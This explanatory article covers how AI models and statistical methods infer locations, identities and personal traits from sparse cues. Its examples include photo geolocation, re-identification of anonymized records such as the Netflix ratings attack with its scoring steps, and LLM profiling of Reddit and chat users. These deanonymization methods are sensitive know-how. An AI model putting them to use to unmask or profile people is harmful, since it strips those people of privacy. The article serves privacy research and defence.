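# Surprising Inferences by AI Models from Sparse Cues

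## What does inference from sparse cues involve, and how is it measured?

Inference from sparse cues means working out something specific, such as a place, a name or a private fact, from a small amount of data that does not state it. In spring 2025, for example, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3, an OpenAI model, a photo of a beach and asked for the location. o3 correctly named Marina State Beach in Monterey, California.

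People argue over such cases because some take them as a sign that a capable mind needs very little observation. Scott Alexander retold Piper's story in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* and connected it to an older dispute about superintelligence. The dispute is over whether a much smarter mind would find routes that nobody else can imagine, as a chimp up a tree cannot imagine a helicopter, or whether the same physical limits bind everyone. Commenters on the beach photo suspected that the model had used hidden location data in the image file, a record from earlier chats of where Piper lived, or her computer's network address.

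Researchers study these inferences under several names. *Re-identification*, or deanonymization, links an unnamed record or account to the person it belongs to. *Attribute inference* works out traits such as a person's age, city or income. *Authorship attribution* identifies who wrote a text, and *geolocation* estimates where someone took a photo. A *side channel* is a physical or timing trace, such as the sound of keystrokes, that unintentionally reveals a system's data.

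### Cues, priors and bits

A *cue* is the data available for an inference, such as one photo, one comment or four location records. A *prior* is what a person or model already considers likely before seeing the cue. For example, tourists take far more photos on Californian beaches than in the middle of a desert, so anyone guessing where an unlabelled photo was taken can favour California before looking at it. An inference from a short cue seems more impressive than it is when people overlook how much the prior contributed.

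In information theory, a *bit* is the amount of information that halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Ten bits cut 1,024 possibilities down to one, and 33 bits do the same for about 8.6 billion, so identifying one of the roughly 8 billion people alive takes about 33 bits. Locating something to within one of the roughly 149 million square kilometres of land on Earth takes about 27 bits if all are equally likely.

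The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, calculates how many bits a fact supplies with the standard formula −log₂(p), where p is the fraction of people for whom the fact is true. Rarer facts supply more bits. A star sign fits one person in 12 and gives 3.58 bits, while a birthday fits one in 365 and gives 8.51. In 2007, living in the Beverly Hills ZIP code 90210, which had 21,733 residents, gave 18.21 bits. Living in 40203, a part of Louisville, Kentucky, with 452 residents, gave 23.81.

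The bits from different facts add up fully only when the facts are independent. A birthday and the Louisville ZIP code together come to 32.32 bits, and gender adds one more. But a birthday and a star sign together still come to 8.51, because the birthday already determines the star sign. Many pairs of facts overlap in part. If someone's birth month is December, learning that they are a Capricorn adds 1.63 bits instead of 3.58, since 10 of the month's 31 days fall under that sign. Cues in photos can overlap too. Palm trees, strong sun and light clothing all mostly follow from a warm climate, so together they give less information than three independent cues would.

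Counting bits also assumes that people are spread evenly over the possibilities, which they aren't. The science writer Brian Hayes (2014) calculated that 87% of Americans would have a unique combination of gender, ZIP code and birth date if the population were spread evenly. Philippe Golle of the Palo Alto Research Center used census data and got a little over 60%. Hayes also relays an objection from Daniel Barth-Jones of Columbia University that nobody can prove a combination is unique without a complete register of the population, so every match is only probable.

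ITIF, a US technology think tank, objected in *33 Bits of Nonsense* (2011) that people were misusing the 33-bit figure to argue that virtually all information should count as personal. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2024) built a more careful tool, a two-parameter model that uses a small experiment to forecast what share of a larger population a technique will identify correctly. The model closely fitted 476 measured curves and strongly outperformed rules of thumb based on counting bits. Counting bits is useful for seeing whether an identification is possible at all, but poor for forecasting how often a method will succeed.

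### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule fixes how far a cue should move a prior. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) has it in words as "conditional probability = unconditional probability × predictive power". The odds form is easier to use:

odds after the cue = odds before the cue × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the cue if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

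Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, gives an example in which either Andrew or Betty will pick up a friend from the airport, with even odds. The friend sees a blue car, which Andrew is twice as likely to drive (1:2 for Betty). The car is already waiting, which is twice as likely with Betty (2:1), and it honks, which is four times as likely with Betty (4:1). Multiplying these odds gives 4:1 for Betty, or an 80% chance that she is driving. In bits, the evidence for Betty is −1, +1 and +2, which sums to +2. The multiplication works only because the three observations are independent in this example.

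Identifying a stranger follows the same steps but starts from much lower odds. Before any cue, the odds that a particular person is the right one are about 1 to 8 billion, or −33 bits. Gaining 33 bits of evidence raises the odds only to about even, because a combination of facts that fits one in 8 billion people will, on average, fit about one other person on Earth. Being 99% sure takes nearly seven more bits.

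Weak cues can also combine to reveal where an ordinary photo was taken. Tan sand rules out few places, and so does a grey sky, but ten independent cues that each favour a location by 2:1 together favour it by about 1,000:1. To use the cues, a guesser has to know these ratios. Someone who has never learned which coasts have tan sand and grey winters gains nothing from either cue, however long they study the photo.

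### What the models contribute

Models get those ratios from training. A *language model* is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. During the main stage of training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). A *vision-language model* takes images as well as text, so it can answer a question about a photo.

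*Stored knowledge* is what a model learned in training and can use without looking anything up. It can include what Californian dunes look like or the habits of a prolific online commenter. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. To make the models rely on stored knowledge alone, they provided no web access, tools, list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing.

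Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. *Reasoning effort* is how much computation a model uses for these steps, and developers offer it as a setting. Anthropic's *Effort* documentation for its Claude models lists five levels, from "low" to "max". The level guides how much computation the model uses but doesn't set a strict limit.

*Tool use* means that a model can take actions such as searching the web, running code or editing an image while it works on a question. The programmer Simon Willison watched o3 work on one of his photos for minutes, cropping it, zooming in on a licence plate, comparing what it found with earlier observations and cropping again. An *agent* is a model that pursues a goal through many such steps with little supervision.

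Researchers can easily confuse these contributions in an experiment. On Claude models, lowering the effort reduces tool calls as well as thinking. If a model with web access does better at high effort, the gain may come from thinking harder or from looking more things up. A test without tools, like the one Desai and colleagues ran, rules out the second explanation.

### Accuracy, recall, precision and base rate

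*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of cases in which a method's first answer is correct. It suits questions that always have an answer, such as where a photo was taken. It counts near misses as failures, as when Alexander showed o3 a patch of brown river water and its fourth guess was the correct river, the Mekong.

Identifying people requires other measures, because a method may decline to answer and the right person may be missing from the *candidate pool*, the set of people or accounts it searches for a match. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard pair, recall and precision. *Recall* is the share of true matches that the method finds, and *precision* is the share of its answers that are correct. A method that answers only when its confidence is very high will have high precision and low recall, so neither measure is very informative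 alone. The paper therefore reports recall at a fixed precision, such as 90% or 99%.

Precision also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the thing sought is among all the cases examined. Here that is the share of people who have any match in the pool. Write π for the base rate and R for recall. Let M be the share of people with a match to whom the method gives the wrong name, and F the share of people without a match for whom it names someone anyway. Then:

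precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

Take a matcher that finds 50% of true matches and stays silent on the other half (so M is zero). For people who have no match, it wrongly names someone 0.1% of the time. Run it on a million people:

| Base rate | People with a match | Correct names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 990 | about 83% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 | about 1,000 | about 5% |

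The matcher is equally good in both rows. By Bayes' rule, an answer from it multiplies the odds of a true match by 500, which is 50% divided by 0.1%. But the odds start at 1 to 99 in one row and 1 to 9,999 in the other. Medical screening has the same problem. Arbital describes an HIV test with a likelihood ratio of about 500:1, used on blood donors of whom one in 100,000 had the virus. A donor who tested positive still had less than a 1% chance of being infected.

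The base rate matters when reading published results because researchers often choose a favorably high one. In most experiments, Lermen and colleagues arranged for every account to have a true match. When they varied the base rate, they calculated that one of their methods would keep at least 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. A strict confidence threshold can in principle maintain that precision by giving up most of the recall.

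But the calculation requires a false-naming rate of about one in a million. The test included only 5,000 accounts without a match, which is too few to show whether the method is that accurate. Zero errors in 5,000 trials is compatible with a true rate as high as 6 in 10,000, and at that rate precision would fall below 2%.

### Surprising compared with whom?

A model can make inferences that laypeople can't, make inferences that even experts can't, or make them for less than an expert would charge. People who argue over these cases are often making different comparisons.

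Beating laypeople is the easiest standard to meet, and most of the astonishment comes from seeing models meet it. This surprise partly reflects how little the audience knows about human skill. Few people have watched a skilled player of GeoGuessr, a game of locating random street photos. Alexander considered the possibility that o3 was near the top of the human range and that ordinary people don't know how high that range goes.

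Showing that a model can outperform experts requires testing both on the same material. o3 narrowly outscored Sam Patterson, a player rated just below GeoGuessr's top division, in a match that Willison (2025) covered in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. However, o3 made the better guess in only two of the five rounds, and five rounds are too few to establish which player is better. Comparisons with experts help test whether intelligence can substitute for observation. If good human players can also place a photo, then the photo and ordinary expertise were enough, and the case is not evidence of an ability beyond human reach.

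Even if a model infers nothing that a skilled investigator couldn't, it can change a great deal by being cheap. Lermen and colleagues say that their models use the same signals such an investigator would recognise, but at a lower cost. Their web-searching agent took minutes to do work that could take a person hours, and it cost $1 to $4 per profile. Most people who post under a pseudonym have relied on nobody being willing to spend hours identifying them.

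## How can a few data points identify someone in an anonymized dataset?

Organizations usually delete names and addresses before sharing records about people, such as hospital records or phone logs. The remaining facts can still identify someone, because few people have the same combination. An attacker who knows some of those facts from elsewhere can look for the one record that matches and read everything else in it.

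### Why records become unique

Each column added to a table multiplies the number of possible combinations of values, while the number of people stays the same. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) applies this reasoning to ZIP code, birth date and sex. If a lifetime is 76 years, there are 365 × 76 × 2 = 55,480 combinations of birth date and sex. The 1990 census counted 248 million Americans in 29,343 ZIP codes, or about 8,500 in each. That gives more than six combinations per resident, so most combinations match nobody, and most of the rest match one person.

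Singling out one person among 248 million takes 27.9 bits of information. A ZIP code supplies up to 14.8 bits, a birth date 14.8 and sex 1, for a total of up to 30.6. With those 2.7 extra bits, if people were spread evenly across the possible combinations, a person would share theirs with 0.15 others on average and have an 86% chance of sharing it with nobody. The real spread is less even because some places, such as college towns, have thousands of residents of nearly the same age.

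Sweeney estimated that 87% of Americans were likely to be unique on ZIP code, birth date and sex. To allow for uneven ages, she divided each ZIP code's residents into eight age groups. She counted everyone in a group as unique if the group had no more people than possible combinations of birth date and sex. This rule overstates how many people are unique, because some people will share a combination while others go unused. For example, there are 7,300 combinations for people aged 25 to 34, and if 7,300 people fall into them at random, only about 37% will have one to themselves.

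*Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (Golle, 2006) estimates that ZIP code, sex and date of birth uniquely identified 61% of the US population in 1990 and 63% in 2000. Golle used census counts of males and females of each age in each ZIP code and assumed that births are spread evenly across the year. If *n* people share a ZIP code, sex and birth year, each has a probability of (364/365)^(n−1) of being the only one with their birthday. That is 76% in a group of 100 and 25% in a group of 500. Golle couldn't explain why his result differed from Sweeney's, though he suspected that coarse age data in the 1990 census contributed. Sweeney's counting rule would have inflated her figure anyway, so Golle's estimate is better.

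Golle's results for 2000 also give the share of people who are unique at different levels of detail:

| Known in addition to sex | Birth year only | Birth month and year | Complete birth date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZIP code | 0.2% | 4.2% | 63.3% |
| County | 0.0% | 0.2% | 14.8% |

Many people who aren't unique can still be narrowed down to a few candidates. Sex, county and full birth date place 43.6% of Americans in a group of five or fewer.

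### From a unique record to a name

Linking a unique record to a name requires a second dataset that contains both the name and the same facts. Sweeney paid $20 for the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. She matched it with hospital records that had no names and identified the records of William Weld, the state's governor.

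She later ran a larger test on the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers make their DNA data public. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of the 1,130 profiles her team reviewed included ZIP code, birth date and sex. Using voter rolls and other public records, the team named 241 of those 579 people, or 42%. The project confirmed 97% of the names, counting nicknames and variant first names as correct. *How unique am I?*, a page on AboutMyInfo from Sweeney's lab, gives a range of 84% to 97% for the share of names that were correct. Most of the names were therefore right, but the team identified well below the 63% of people that Golle's estimate might lead one to expect. Public records don't list everyone, so some people with a unique combination of the three details have no entry to match.

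### Unique in the sample, or in the population?

Gaps in the second dataset also make an attacker's matches less certain. In a 2012 re-examination of the Weld case, Daniel Barth-Jones argued that the voter list left out a large part of Cambridge's population, so any unlisted man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code could have been the patient instead. He also argued that Weld was identifiable mainly because his hospitalization had been in the news, unlike most patients'.

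The same problem arises when the anonymized dataset is only a sample. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) describes a hypothetical health insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers. An employer finds exactly one record with an employee's birth date, sex, ZIP code and diagnosis. The insurer can reply that the record may belong to one of its 99,000 other customers. Some companies use this argument to claim that sampled data are anonymous.

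Rocher and colleagues answered by calculating how likely such a match is to be right. Let *p* be the probability that a random person has a given combination of facts, and *n* the size of the whole population. Then:

chance that the person is unique = (1 − p)^(n−1)

chance that a match is correct = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

The chance of a correct match is higher than the chance that the person is unique, because an attacker who picks one of two people with identical facts is still right half the time. A combination's frequency, *p*, is hard to estimate when the combination is so rare that the sample may contain it once or not at all. Rocher and colleagues fitted a statistical model to how common each value is and how strongly each pair of columns is related, so that it could estimate the frequency of any combination. When they trained it on 1% samples of US census data, about 5% of the records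 it rated more than 95% likely to be unique were not unique.

The paper estimated a 58% chance that the three facts were unique to Weld and a 77% chance that Sweeney had identified the right man. Barth-Jones was therefore right that those facts could not prove the match, although it was probably correct. If the hospital records had also included Weld's number of children, five, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%. With 15 demographic facts, 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique. The paper's abstract extends that figure to all Americans, but the calculation used Massachusetts data.

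Sampling therefore offers little protection once records have many columns. But the calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the attacker's facts match the record exactly. A mistyped birth date could make the attacker miss the right record or match the wrong one.

### The Netflix Prize attack

Records of behaviour can have thousands of columns, most of them blank for any one person. In October 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found that when most subscribers were compared with any other subscriber, fewer than half of the films rated by either person had been rated by both.

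Their attack works even if some of the attacker's information is wrong:

1. The attacker lists a few films that the target has rated, with approximate ratings and dates.
2. The algorithm scores every record in the dataset. Each listed film that also appears in the record adds w × (e^(−r/1.5) + e^(−d/30)), where *r* is the difference between the two ratings in stars and *d* is the difference between the dates in days. The weight *w* is 1/log(number of subscribers who rated the film).
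3. It subtracts the second-best score from the best and divides the gap by the standard deviation of all the scores.
4. If the result is above 1.5, it returns the best record. Otherwise it returns no match.

The weight makes films with few ratings count for more. A film with 100 ratings gets 2.5 times the weight of one with 100,000, since a stranger is much less likely to have seen it. Errors reduce the score gradually. A film with the exact rating and date adds 2*w*, while one that is off by a star and two weeks adds about 1.1*w*. A completely wrong entry adds little or nothing, but the true record can still have the highest score because of the other films.

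The gap in step 3 guards against false matches. Netflix had released only about an eighth of its subscribers' records, so the target's record might be missing, and another record would then have the highest score. To test the safeguard, Narayanan and Shmatikov deleted the target's record and ran the algorithm again. With enough information about the target, the algorithm was very likely to correctly return no match.

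The attack could single out 99% of subscribers from eight ratings, even if two were entirely wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough to single out 68%. To identify a subscriber among the other 32%, the attacker needed only about three more bits of information, equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely records, compared with 19 bits at the start. Without dates, the attack could single out 84% of subscribers from eight films, six of them correct, provided the films were outside the 500 most popular.

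A few facts can identify someone because each one rules out most of the wrong records. Suppose a dataset has 480,189 records, and each wrong record has a 10% chance of matching each known fact, independently of the others. With eight known facts, the expected number of wrong records that match them all is 480,189 × 0.1⁸, or about 0.005. A dataset ten times as large would require only one more fact to reach the same number. Narayanan and Shmatikov proved a general bound of this form, in which the number of facts needed grows with the logarithm of the number of records.

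To link names to the anonymized records, the researchers compared them with public film ratings on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb). They checked only a few dozen IMDb users, because the site's terms restricted automated collection. Two users had strong matches. The best-matching record was 28 standard deviations ahead of the second-best for one user and 15 for the other. For nearly all the other users, the gap was no more than two. One matched record included ratings that the person had not posted on IMDb and that suggested their politics and religion.

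Narayanan and Shmatikov could not confirm the two matches and called the test a proof of concept. The 99% figure applies to an attacker who already has mostly correct facts about a subscriber in the dataset. It doesn't measure how many subscribers someone could actually have named.

### Phone locations and card purchases

People's daily movements are about as distinctive as their taste in films. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the antenna nearest the phone, and four such points were enough to single out 95% of people. Making the data coarser did little to protect anonymity, because uniqueness fell only with about the tenth root of the resolution. By that formula, making the data ten times coarser reduces uniqueness by about a fifth.

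In 2015 de Montjoye and other colleagues repeated the exercise with three months of card purchases by 1.1 million people. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases singled out 90% of them. Adding the approximate price raised the risk of identification by 22% on average.

*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* estimates that four points would single out 93% of people in a population of 60 million, with a lower bound of 22%. Even the lower bound is far above the 5% risk that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data treats as acceptable. The estimate addresses critics' objection that a person who is unique among a million customers may not be unique in a whole country.

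These studies took the known points from the dataset itself, so they measure what an attacker with perfectly accurate information could do. A real attacker would have to get the points from other sources, such as dated photos or a colleague's memory of where someone had lunch.

### Recognizing people by their habits

All of these attacks need facts from the same period as the anonymized records, but machine learning relaxed that requirement. *Anonymization*, a review of the field, distinguishes matching, which compares records, from profiling, which compares habits that persist over time. An attacker who uses profiling can take someone's data from this month and find that person in last year's records.

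In *Interaction data are identifiable even across long periods of time*, Creţu, Monti and colleagues (2022) identified people in a dataset of call and text records from 43,606 phone subscribers. For each person and week, they computed features such as the number of contacts and how concentrated the person's calls were on a few of them. A neural network condensed these features, together with those of the person's contacts, into a short list of numbers, or profile. They trained the network to produce similar profiles for the same person in different weeks and dissimilar profiles for different people. To identify someone, an attacker computes a profile from a week of records known to be theirs and looks for the nearest profile in the anonymized data.

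The nearest profile belonged to the right person 52% of the time when the records were a week apart, and still 24% of the time when they were 20 weeks apart. Accuracy dipped in weeks with a national holiday, which suggests the network had learned people's weekly routines. Without the contacts' own interactions, the one-week figure fell to 15%. In a smaller test, the method identified 26% of 587 students from Bluetooth records of who was near whom.

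Much of the gain came from the learned profiles. An earlier method that used hand-designed features identified only 0.3% of the phone subscribers, and 8.3% after Creţu and colleagues added their own behavioural features. Their network did about as well on people outside its training data as on people in it, so it had learned a general way of comparing habits and had not just memorized individuals. But the task was easier because every person they looked for was in the candidate pool.

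Other habits can also stay consistent enough over time to identify someone. *Expanding the attack surface* used profiles from one period to identify 79% of half a million people by their locations in another period, and 65% of 85,000 people by their grocery shopping. Language models have since made it possible to link accounts through free text, without a table of records.

### How accuracy falls as the pool grows

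A method that picks the right person out of 500 may fail among 50 million, because more people come close to matching. Rocher and colleagues later developed a two-parameter scaling law that forecasts this decline in *correctness*, the share of people a method identifies correctly when everyone it looks for is in the pool. If four people have identical data, each counts as a quarter of a correct identification.

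One parameter is entropy, the average number of bits in the information the attacker uses. The other, "tail complexity", describes how much of the population has rare values. A researcher measures how often a method is correct in several small groups of people, finds the parameters that fit best, and extends the curve to larger ones. For example, a method that is 99% correct among 100 people and 80% correct among 1,000 should be about 21% correct among 10,000.

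Because of the second parameter, 33 bits is a poor guide to whether a method can identify anyone on Earth. With an average of 40 bits per person and a pool of 7.53 billion, correctness can be 99% or 45%, depending on the tail. The average can be high because some people have extremely rare values, while many others share common ones and remain hard to tell apart.

Rocher and colleagues used the law to compare methods that other researchers had tested on pools of very different sizes. They forecast that one face recognition system could identify 62% of all people on Earth from a single photo, and that simple browser settings could identify 75% of 4 billion devices. Two other methods, one using Creţu and colleagues' interaction profiles and one using writing style and tested on 500 authors, lost accuracy quickly in larger pools. These forecasts apply to particular methods. A better method could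 extract more information from the same text or phone records, so its accuracy could change differently with pool size.

The law becomes less accurate the further one extends the curve. Typical errors were between 4 and 10 percentage points when the target pool was ten times as large as the biggest one measured, and between 23 and 33 points when it was a thousand times as large. The face recognition forecast extends the curve even further, from one million faces to 7.53 billion, so 62% is a rough guess.

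### What k-anonymity and differential privacy guarantee

*k-anonymity* requires every combination of the columns that an attacker might know to appear in at least *k* records. A publisher can achieve this by making values coarser, for example by replacing birth dates with birth years, and by removing unusual records. Matching on those columns then never narrows the search to fewer than *k* records. However, *k*-anonymity doesn't hide a diagnosis that all *k* people share, and it depends on the publisher correctly guessing which columns an attacker knows. In the Netflix data, any film could help identify someone. Grouping such sparse records until they look alike would destroy most of the information that made them useful.

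A procedure for releasing data has *differential privacy* if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is a number the publisher chooses. Such procedures usually add random noise to totals or other results. The release can raise an attacker's odds that someone's record was included by at most the same factor, or about 10.5% if ε is 0.1. This limit holds whatever other datasets the attacker has. However, a smaller ε requires more noise, which makes results less accurate, especially for small groups. Differential privacy also doesn't prevent inferences from general patterns. If a study with differential privacy establishes that smoking causes cancer, an insurer can still conclude that a known smoker is at higher risk, even if that smoker never took part.

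## What can a model tell about a person from ordinary writing?

Inferences from ordinary writing rely on general patterns. When people complain about their commute or ask for advice about school fees, they use words and mention habits that are more common in some places, age groups and professions than in others. Earlier programs mostly guessed age or gender, and researchers had to train each one on labelled examples. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero et al., 2023) found that general-purpose language models could infer eight traits without special training.

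### How two words point to Melbourne

Staab and colleagues give the example of a comment about a bad intersection on the writer's way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". They invented all the comments they printed, to protect real users, but kept them close to real ones. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, correctly placed the writer in Melbourne. In a hook turn, a driver who wants to turn right pulls over to the left of the intersection and waits for the lights to change. Melbourne uses the rule to keep cars off its tram tracks, and few other cities have it.

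Almost all the information is in the words "hook turn". "Commute" and "always" also help, because they suggest a resident rather than a tourist who came across the rule once.

To infer from a mention of a "hook turn" that a writer lives in Melbourne, a guesser needs a prior probability for Melbourne and an estimate of how much more common the phrase is there than elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 people who discuss their commute in English on Reddit lives in Melbourne, and that Melbourne commuters are 1,000 times as likely as others to mention a hook turn. A mention then raises the odds of Melbourne from 1:99 to about 10:1, a probability of 91%. If the phrase were only 100 times as common there, perhaps because cyclists in other cities also use it, the odds would be about even.

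### The test on Reddit profiles

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users, written between 2012 and early 2016 in forums likely to contain personal details. Two of the researchers read the comments and recorded whatever they could work out about each user's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They also rated how certain they were and how hard each answer was to find. They could see which forum a comment came from and search the web for the harder cases, while the models got only the text and date of each comment.

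GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of the 1,066 labels that the labellers were at least "quite certain" about, and one of its first three was correct for 95.2%. The smallest version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, scored 51%, and the largest scored 66%.

These scores cover only the traits a labeller managed to infer. Eight traits for each of 520 people would make 4,160 answers, and the test includes about a quarter of them. So GPT-4's result doesn't mean it could fill in 85% of a typical user's profile.

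The labels are also guesses, because nobody asked the users. When a second labeller checked part of the dataset, the two labellers agreed on 222 of the 246 labels that both were confident about. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on those 222, so some of its apparent mistakes probably came from doubtful labels. But bad labels can also inflate a score. If the labeller and the model both assume that a commenter who discusses engineering is a man, the model's answer is marked correct even if the commenter is a woman.

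Human labelling took 112 hours, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 labelled the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20, with eight requests running at once. That is about 240 times as fast, at about a hundredth of the cost. The human hours include rating every answer for certainty and difficulty, which someone who only wanted the profiles could skip.

### How often do users nearly state the answer?

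The difficulty ratings help separate inference from reading. In this table, the accuracy column covers only age, location, birthplace, occupation and income:

| Difficulty | Example of a cue | Labels | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stated outright | "I am 19 years old" | 311 | 85.0% |
| 2: little deduction | A wife and a second child due in April | 561 | 78.2% |
| 3: some reasoning | Finished high school five years ago | 223 | 77.9% |
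| 4: needs a web search | A local spot for ice cream | 66 | 84.2% |
| 5: needs a search and much effort | A street corner, plus a hint about when the city legalized cannabis | 23 | 69.2% |

Nearly three-quarters of the labels are at the first two levels, where users state the answer or nearly state it. The 85.5% therefore mostly measures how well a model collects details people mention in passing. This is less surprising than the hook turn example, but it is still a privacy problem, since few people remember everything they have mentioned over several years.

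The harder levels contain better evidence of inference, but not much of it. The level 5 score comes from only 13 answers, nine of them correct. GPT-4 did better at level 4 than at level 3 because, according to Staab and colleagues, level 4 cues often require an obscure fact but little reasoning. In one example, a 23-year-old in Switzerland mentions "obligatory RS" before university. RS is military recruit school, which is compulsory only for men, so the writer is probably male. A labeller has to look up this fact, which a model may already have learned in training.

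### What would the commonest answer score?

High accuracy can mean very little if one answer is right for most people. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes an attack on census data that inferred people's race and ethnicity from their age, sex and neighbourhood. The attack did no better than assigning everyone the majority group, so it demonstrated no vulnerability.

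Staab and colleagues didn't report such a baseline for the Reddit profiles, but other experiments in their paper allow the comparison. GPT-4 identified the author's gender 90.2% of the time on a set of Twitter accounts with equal numbers of men and women, where guessing the same gender every time would score 50%. The best specialized program in a 2018 competition had reached 82.2% on a similar test. In another experiment, a GPT-4 chatbot made small talk with simulated users and tried to discover their traits without being noticed. It correctly guessed their sex 67.9% of the time and their location 60.3% of the time. The location result is much more impressive, because random guessing would get about half the sexes right but almost none of the locations.

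A later dataset makes it possible to estimate baselines for most of the eight traits. For SynthPAI, which they describe in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 invent 300 people and write 7,823 forum comments in their voices. The instructions were to reflect each person's profile strongly without stating the traits. The team then reviewed the labels by hand and kept those that matched the profiles. The last column below estimates the score of a constant guess from the published mix of profiles:

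| Trait | Reddit, GPT-4 | SynthPAI, GPT-4 | SynthPAI, constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | at least 50% |
| Birthplace | 92.7% | 88.0% | low |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | just over 20% |
| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | low |
| Age (within 5 years) | 78.3% | 69.4% | about 30% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | about 3% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | at least 25% |
| Income (4 levels) | 62.5% | 66.7% | about 50% |

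Subtracting the baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, changes the ranking of traits. Sex has the highest accuracy, but its baseline is also high, and a correct answer supplies at most one bit of information. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) attributes the higher accuracy on traits such as gender to the small number of options. Occupation has middling accuracy but a low baseline, because the most common job in SynthPAI belongs to only about nine of its 300 invented people. Those people live in 163 different places, so picking the right one would supply 7.3 bits if all were equally likely. Income is the weakest result, only about 17 points better than always answering "medium".

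Even these baselines are easy to beat, because they leave out everything else an attacker knows. For example, someone who posts in a forum about Houston probably lives there, and an attacker could guess that without a language model.

GPT-4 scored about 10 points lower overall on SynthPAI than on real profiles. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute much of the drop to real users who state their location, age or income outright, which their invented users could not do. SynthPAI also has a bias that makes inference easier. GPT-4 generated the comments from its learned associations with, say, a divorced nurse in her fifties, so the text probably contains the cues that a similar model would use to identify one. Forty human participants could barely distinguish the comments from real ones, but this doesn't show that real nurses leave the same cues.

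### Agents that build whole profiles

Staab and colleagues gave a model all of a user's comments in one prompt. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoProfiler, a system that divides the work among four agents. One agent plans, a second downloads the user's posts in batches of ten, a third infers traits from each batch, and a fourth merges the results and resolves contradictions. AutoProfiler has no fixed list of traits, so it can pick up unexpected ones. For example, a user's worry about fitting into a Miata, a small sports car, hints at their height.

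On SynthPAI, reading in small batches improved accuracy more than using a newer model. When Du and colleagues switched from GPT-4 to GPT-5 but kept the original single-prompt method, accuracy rose by less than five percentage points on every trait. AutoProfiler, which reads in small batches, raised GPT-5's accuracy from 78.2% to 97.5% on occupation, from 71.9% to 84.8% on age and from 68.4% to 78.9% on income. GPT-5 came out after SynthPAI was public, so it may have seen the dataset in training, which may have inflated its scores.

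The team also ran AutoProfiler on 250 very active Reddit users, who had an average of 857 posts and comments each. It produced about 86 traits per person. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 traits and accepted every one that AutoProfiler had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, which was 98% of the sample. But they had no independent information about these users, so they could judge only whether a trait seemed right from the posts.

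A test on the Twitter accounts of academics and PhD students was more demanding because the researchers could check the results against personal homepages. About 90% of the traits that AutoProfiler inferred with GPT-5 were correct. With GPT-4, each profile took about 30 seconds and $0.59, while a person would need roughly an hour.

An attacker can use traits inferred in this way to re-identify a person. Du and colleagues took the ten Reddit users whose profiles seemed most identifying and entered their traits into LinkedIn's search filters. This left fewer than five candidates for each user. For one user, filtering by location, occupation, education and gender left a single match.

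### Inference from chat histories

People tell chatbots things they might not post on a forum. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the study's most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 attributes from a single conversation.

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, measured how well a model infers personal traits across many users, with better labels than the Reddit studies had. They collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, who reported their own age and country. About a third of the donated messages contained personal information. The researchers removed messages in which users directly stated traits such as age, gender or religion, then asked Llama 3.3, an open model, to infer age bracket,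 gender and country from the rest.

The paper reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Its results for each group also allow a calculation of plain accuracy:

| Trait | Llama 3.3 | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Country | about 81% | 43% (India) |
| Gender | about 76% | 66% (male) |
| Age bracket | about 52% | 40% (25–34) |

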